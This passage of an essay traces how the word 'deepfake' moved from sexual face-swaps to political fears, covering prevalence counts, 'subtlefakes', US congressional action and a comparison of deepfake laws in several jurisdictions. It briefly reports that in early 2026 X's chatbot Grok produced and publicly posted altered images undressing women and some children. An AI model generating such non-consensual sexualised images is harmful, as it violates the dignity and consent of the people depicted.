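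This omission affected the remedies the coverage proposed. The stories in Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's sample recommended detection software, warning labels, more sceptical readers and better fact-checking. These measures address viewers who might believe a fake, but do little for a woman whose classmates know the video is fake and share it anyway. Mahr argues that the main wrong in a sexual deepfake is making and spreading it without consent, whether or not anyone believes it. She describes an Indian journalist whose enemies circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in 2018 in retaliation for her work. Few people thought it was real, but rape threats followed. The case was both political and sexual, so counting it as only one would leave out part of what happened.

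### Were the political fears premature?

There was a good argument for worrying early, since people trust what they see and hear more readily than what they read, and by the time a forged video had swung an election it would be too late to prepare. Suspicion of deepfakes could also do damage when no video had been faked. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked strange in it, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said he had suffered a severe stroke.

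In June 2019, a Malaysian government minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts could find no sign of manipulation in that video either. The Malaysian case is stronger evidence than the Gabonese one that the idea of deepfakes mattered, since the minister's defence would have sounded absurd three years earlier. The Gabonese soldiers could have complained about an absent president and an odd video even if nobody had known the word.

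Sceptics pointed out how little had happened. "The apocalypse is a little overhyped in my view," Siddharth Garg of New York University said in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Spectrum's reporter noted that cruder fakes troubled politics more often. The best-known of these, a May 2019 video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words, was made without AI by slowing the footage down. It had more than six million views on Twitter by the end of July. In 2023 the historian Daniel Immerwahr argued at length in The New Yorker that, after six years of warnings, the feared collapse of trust had not come.

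Later evidence mostly supports him on political deception. In November 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* described an analysis of Purdue University's database of political deepfakes, with particular attention to the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the fakes were not meant to mislead anyone. Some were absurd jokes about politicians, some promoted a cause or taught viewers about deepfakes, and many tried to make a candidate look good. But the analysis counts fakes and classifies their makers' intentions. One convincing forgery just before a vote could matter more than many jokes, and the count does not measure whether people have become quicker to dismiss genuine footage.

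Cole's colleagues at 404 Media still have this worry. In August 2026 they released a podcast interview with Hany Farid, *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality*. Deception has also become a practical problem outside politics. One of Merriam-Webster's recent examples of the word, from an April 2026 Wired article, describes North Koreans using deepfakes to change their faces in fraudulent job interviews.

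### Counting deepfakes

The figure most often quoted in this argument is that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic. It comes from a count in June and July 2019 by Ajder's team at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection technology. They found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December. Of these, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, and the remaining 622 were of other kinds. Every pornographic video they analysed showed a woman, while 61 per cent of the people in the YouTube deepfakes were men.

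The team searched the ten most popular mainstream sites for "deepfake" and found the specialist sites through Google and links on forums. On YouTube, a search for the word brings up mostly videos about deepfakes, so there they counted only channels that specialised in making them. They would therefore have missed a political fake on an ordinary channel, and they did not search Facebook or Twitter. Ajder told Spectrum that they had also largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet. The true share of pornography may have been below 96 per cent, but it would still have been a majority unless the team missed more than 20 non-pornographic videos for each one they found.

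Their finding that 99 per cent of the women worked in entertainment is much less reliable. The team took names mostly from video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people, so it probably missed women who were not famous.

Later counts are larger but no more complete. Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, found 49,081 videos in June 2020. *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) reports this as a 330 per cent increase in a year, but the count was about 3.3 times the 2019 total, which is an increase of 234 per cent. For 2023, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey paper, cites a count of 95,820 from the website Home Security Heroes. Mahr, who calls the site a tech blog, cites its estimate that 98 per cent were pornographic.

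These counts cover only videos, and much of the abuse has moved to still pictures. *Behind the Deepfake* also cites news reports that people had used tools on the messaging app Telegram to make fake nudes of more than 680,000 women, about seven times the number of videos in the 2023 count. In early 2026, people on X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and within days, Mahr writes, hundreds of the altered pictures were on the site. Counting files on pornography sites therefore misses most of what matters. Making sexual images of women still seems to be the main use of deepfakes, as Cole argued in 2018, but nobody has a good estimate of the share.

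### Subtlefakes

On 20 August 2026 Maiberg proposed a new word, "subtlefakes", for pictures he had been seeing on X for some months. They are AI images that make a celebrity's appearance slightly more revealing or provocative than it was. Someone takes a real photograph of an actress on a red carpet and lowers the neckline of her dress, or generates a gym selfie that she never took. One actress posted some of the originals beside the fakes. In one original she was smiling over her shoulder in a parking lot, and in the fake she was bending over.

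The word "subtlefakes" is modelled on "cheap fakes", the research institute Data & Society's 2019 term for media that people manipulate without AI or other advanced tools. Subtlefakes do use AI, and they are deepfakes under any current dictionary definition. Maiberg wanted a separate name because they are believable. He writes that nobody at Motherboard thought Gal Gadot had made a pornographic film. However good such a video looks, viewers can guess that a film star has not released pornography through a stranger's account. They have no such clue when a fake shows only a slightly more daring dress. Maiberg looks at AI images for a living, and he doubts he would have spotted the subtlefakes while scrolling.

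He found them mostly on verified accounts that X pays according to how many people see their posts, and he estimates that they have been viewed millions of times. This is one reporter's observation, not a systematic count. The pictures do not fit the division journalists settled into in 2018 between sexual fakes that humiliate women and political fakes that deceive the public, because a subtlefake sexualises a woman without her consent and most people who see it will think it is a photograph.

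## How the word and the problem reached legislation

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's Lawfare post *Deepfakes*, published on 21 February 2018, was one of the first legal essays on the subject and drew on both of Cole's early stories. It opens with "We are truly f\*\*ked", from the headline of her 24 January report, which they call Motherboard's "spot-on reaction" to face-swapped sex videos. Without naming her, they also quote a phrase from her December article about "people doing and saying things they never did".

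### Chesney and Citron's argument

They began with the harm to individuals. Putting a woman's face into a sex scene takes away her agency and can wreck her career, they wrote, and stalkers were sure to do it. They expected blackmail and fake evidence of affairs to follow. But they called the sex videos "just the tip of the iceberg" and spent more of the post on democracy and national security. They imagined, for example, a fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election and fake officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles. They expected little help from the law, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most liability for what their users post.

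Chesney and Citron (2018) argued in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article that they posted as a draft in July, that the ability to make deepfakes would spread quickly because it depends on published knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon needs scarce materials. They argued that the fakes would also spread widely on social media, because people pass on what others seem to believe and are drawn to whatever is new and negative. They used the term "liar's dividend" for the way that growing public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They found no single remedy, and they warned against one that companies might sell, a service that would record a client's whole life to provide an alibi, because it would destroy the client's privacy.

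In the final version of their article (2019), Chesney and Citron explain that the label "deep fake" came from pornographic face-swaps and that they use it "more broadly". They add that others had already foreseen that the fakes would spread beyond pornography, and the first source they cite for this is Cole's January story. So they used her reporting to support the wider meaning of the word, although she complained that same year that this meaning had pushed sex and consent aside.

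### The first moves in Congress

Senators were mentioning deepfakes in hearings by the spring of 2018. According to Vice's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes*, Marco Rubio raised them in May at a confirmation hearing for a counterintelligence post, and Mark Warner and Angus King raised them at a hearing on foreign influence in social media.

On 13 September Representatives Adam Schiff and Stephanie Murphy, both Democrats, and Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, wrote to Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, as PBS reported in *Lawmakers want to know how ‘deepfake’ videos of real people could threaten national security* (2018). They asked whether foreign governments had used deepfakes against the United States and what the intelligence agencies could do about it, and requested an answer by 14 December. They listed blackmail first but called misinformation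 "of greater concern for national security". In a passage quoted by FedScoop, they reminded Coats of his own warnings about disinformation in elections. They used the word that Cole had helped to spread but did not mention pornography or Motherboard. Vice, reporting on the letter, agreed that Congress should look into the matter but thought the serious threat might be to consent and "ownership of one's own body".

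The first Senate bill with "deep fake" in its title was the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018*, which Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced on 21 December. Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) calls it the first of its kind. The bill defined a deep fake as a record that would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer" to be authentic. Making or sharing one to help commit a crime or a civil wrong would have carried up to two years in prison. The maximum rose to ten years if the fake could be expected to affect an election, foreign relations or other government proceedings, or to facilitate violence, which shows that Sasse thought these harms were the worst. The bill did not mention sexual images, though it might have covered a fake that someone posted to harass a former partner. It did not name Cole either, but that means little because bills do not have footnotes.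 The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Sasse introduced it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

In January 2019 Coats told Congress that he expected hostile foreign powers to try to use deepfakes, according to The Hill. The House Intelligence Committee held its hearing on 13 June. Schiff's opening statement as chairman, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”* (2019), began with the 2016 election, when he had feared that Russia would mix forged documents in with the stolen ones. He played a cloned voice and a clip of Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on a comedian's body, and imagined a fake of a candidate taking a bribe, but did not mention sexual deepfakes.

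"Let's begin as the deep-fake trend did", wrote Citron (2019), a witness, in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, "with fabricated sex videos". Her footnote on the trend's origin cites Cole's article of 11 December 2017. She then described an Australian woman whose photographs someone had used in fake pornography, posted beside her home address. The police told the woman they could do nothing. Courthouse News reported that Citron also told the committee in person about an Indian journalist whose enemies had circulated a fake sex video of her.

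That footnote is the clearest documentary link between the article and Congress. It put Cole's reporting into the committee's record as evidence of how the abuse had started. Schiff gave other reasons for convening the committee, namely Russia, the coming 2020 election and the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi.

### Five definitions

Citron told the committee that no law specifically addressed deepfakes. Eighteen days later, a change to Virginia law took effect that extended the state's 2014 ban on "revenge porn", the spreading of real intimate pictures without consent, to faked ones. Texas followed in September with an election law. These two states and three later lawmakers described what they were regulating quite differently.

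| Law | Term | Key words of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2019 | none | a person "whose image was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" a picture |
| Texas, September 2019 | "deep fake video" | "created with the intent to deceive" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "deep fake" | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | "digital forgery" | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" |
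| England and Wales, amendments of 2023 and 2025 | "purported intimate image", in the offence of creating one | "appears to show" the person in an intimate state |

Suppose a man swaps the face of a former girlfriend, who is not famous, into a pornographic film. He puts the word FAKE across the bottom and posts the video on a public website without her consent.

Virginia's law covers this video, despite the label, because her face is recognisable. But a prosecutor must prove that he acted maliciously and meant to coerce, harass or intimidate her. That may be difficult if he posted it for strangers on a forum and hoped she would never find out.

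The Texas law of 2019 does not help her because it applied only to videos published within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The label would also be good evidence that he did not intend to deceive anyone.

Under the EU AI Act, people who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. He has already done so, and the duty probably does not apply to him anyway, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A business that sold such videos would have to label them, but the Act's labelling rule would not require the woman's consent. Her protection in the EU has to come mainly from a 2024 directive on violence against women. By June 2027, member states must make it a crime to publish such fakes where serious harm is likely.

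The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish a digital forgery of an adult without consent if the publisher intends harm, including psychological harm, or the publication causes it. The Act excludes matters of public concern and anything the person shown had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, but neither exclusion applies here. A forgery must be indistinguishable from a real picture "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", so the publisher's lawyer could argue that a video with FAKE written across it is easy to distinguish. A prosecutor would answer that the test concerns how the woman's body and face look, which a caption doesn't change. The prosecutor's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the wording permits either. Whatever happens to the publisher, the woman can ask the website to take the video down. If the Act covers the site, the site must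 do so within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The law of England and Wales gives the strongest protection to a woman shown in a sexual deepfake. Making the video is one offence and sharing it is another. For both, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the woman did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe that she did. The prosecutor does not have to prove malice or harm. Labelling the video as fake is unlikely to prevent a conviction, because the video still appears to show her.

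The two laws in the table that use the word "deep fake" protect her the least. Both depend on deception, the danger that concerned Schiff and Sasse, while the laws that do protect her depend on consent and don't use the word. A 2023 Texas law on sexual videos is an exception, since it reuses the state's earlier phrase "deep fake video" and keeps the requirement of an intent to deceive.

These laws do little for the performer whose body is in the film. Cole has argued in 404 Media that lawmakers forget there are at least two people in every deepfake. The Take It Down Act may not protect a performer whose face has been replaced, because she may no longer be identifiable and had exposed her body commercially. Alia Janine complained in the December 2017 article that the videos were disrespectful to the performers as well as to the actresses, and American criminal law still does not address that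 complaint well.

### The laws in late 2026

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up their removal systems, and the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing that duty in May 2026. Advocates of online speech think the 48-hour limit for removing reported material invites abuse, because a company that must decide that quickly, and is penalized only for leaving material up, has a reason to delete whatever anyone reports.

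James Strahler of Ohio received the first sentence under the Act on 8 September, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years*. He had sent women threats, pictures recorded in secret, and AI images that showed one of them having sex with male relatives. According to A&E, he also sent videos to a woman's boss and co-workers. Investigators found more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office. He had also made and posted sexual images of boys from his community.

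Strahler's 15-year sentence is a poor guide to the penalties under the Act itself. Strahler pleaded guilty to three federal counts, which The Washington Times (2026) lists as cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The Act's maximum for publishing a forgery is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, so most of the sentence must rest on the other two counts. In June 2026 the Justice Department also used another tool, seizing websites that published forged nudes (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

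When the Grok scandal began around the New Year of 2026, X did not yet have to comply with the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule. The chatbot posted its altered pictures publicly. Many showed women, and some showed children, in bikinis or other swimwear. Such pictures of adults generally fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual activity.

X restricted Grok's image editing in mid-January, after Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own later that month. The British government also hurried a law into force. In June 2025 Parliament had made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake, but ministers had not set a starting date, and the offence took effect only on 6 February 2026. Ministers announced the step in response to the scandal, so in this case the scandal can be shown to have sped up the law.

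The U.S. Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act during the same weeks. Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham and seven other senators had introduced it in May 2025 as the *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025*. It would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual forgeries, with damages of $150,000 or more. It would also close the gap in the example above by covering forgeries whether or not they are labeled. The bill then went to the House, where an earlier version had died after the Senate passed it in 2024.

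Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for such apps or for Grok, but thinks the ban is unconstitutionally broad. Laws against publishing a particular image are easier to defend than laws against a tool, which may also have lawful uses.

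The AI Act requires deepfakes to be labelled from 2 August 2026. A related rule requires companies to put machine-readable marks in their generators' output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to comply with that rule for existing generators, but it did not propose delaying the labelling of deepfakes.

### Did the article put deepfakes on the agenda?

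The case for Cole's influence rests on Citron, who quoted Motherboard in February 2018 and cited it in July and again to Congress in June 2019. This is good evidence that the reporting shaped how an influential scholar described the problem. But Citron had already published *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* and an article on criminalising revenge porn in 2014, so Cole gave her a new and alarming example of an abuse she had studied for years.

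Alarm over fake news explains more of what Congress did in 2018 and 2019. On the day Cole's January story appeared, the writer Julian Sanchez tweeted that the prospect of swapping anyone's face into pornography was "incredibly creepy", but that his first thought was how bad fake news would get. Chesney and Citron quoted him in the opening paragraph of their paper. Cole's reporting vividly showed people like Sanchez what the technology could do, and the 2016 election had already given them a reason to see it as a threat to politics. Without that election, the House Intelligence Committee would have had much less reason to take up a story about Reddit pornography.

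Academic research had also reached part of the government before Cole wrote about deepfakes. An Associated Press story in the Santa Monica Daily Press reported in September 2018 that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was two years into a four-year programme to detect faked images and video. Chesney and Citron illustrated their post with a still from a University of Washington project of July 2017 that made Barack Obama appear to speak words from other recordings. Specialists would probably have brought the subject to Congress eventually, but Cole's reporting showed an anonymous hobbyist doing something similar at home, which made the warnings about rapid spread much easier to believe.

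The campaign against non-consensual imagery is the strongest rival explanation for the laws on sexual images. The Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime to share altered intimate images in August 2017, a month before the user deepfakes opened his Reddit account. About two weeks before Cole's first article, U.S. senators introduced a federal bill against sharing real intimate images. Virginia only had to amend its 2014 law. The Take It Down Act came much later and had a more immediate cause. In 2023, a classmate of a Texas schoolgirl used an app to make fake nudes of her, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz, the act's sponsor, took up her case.
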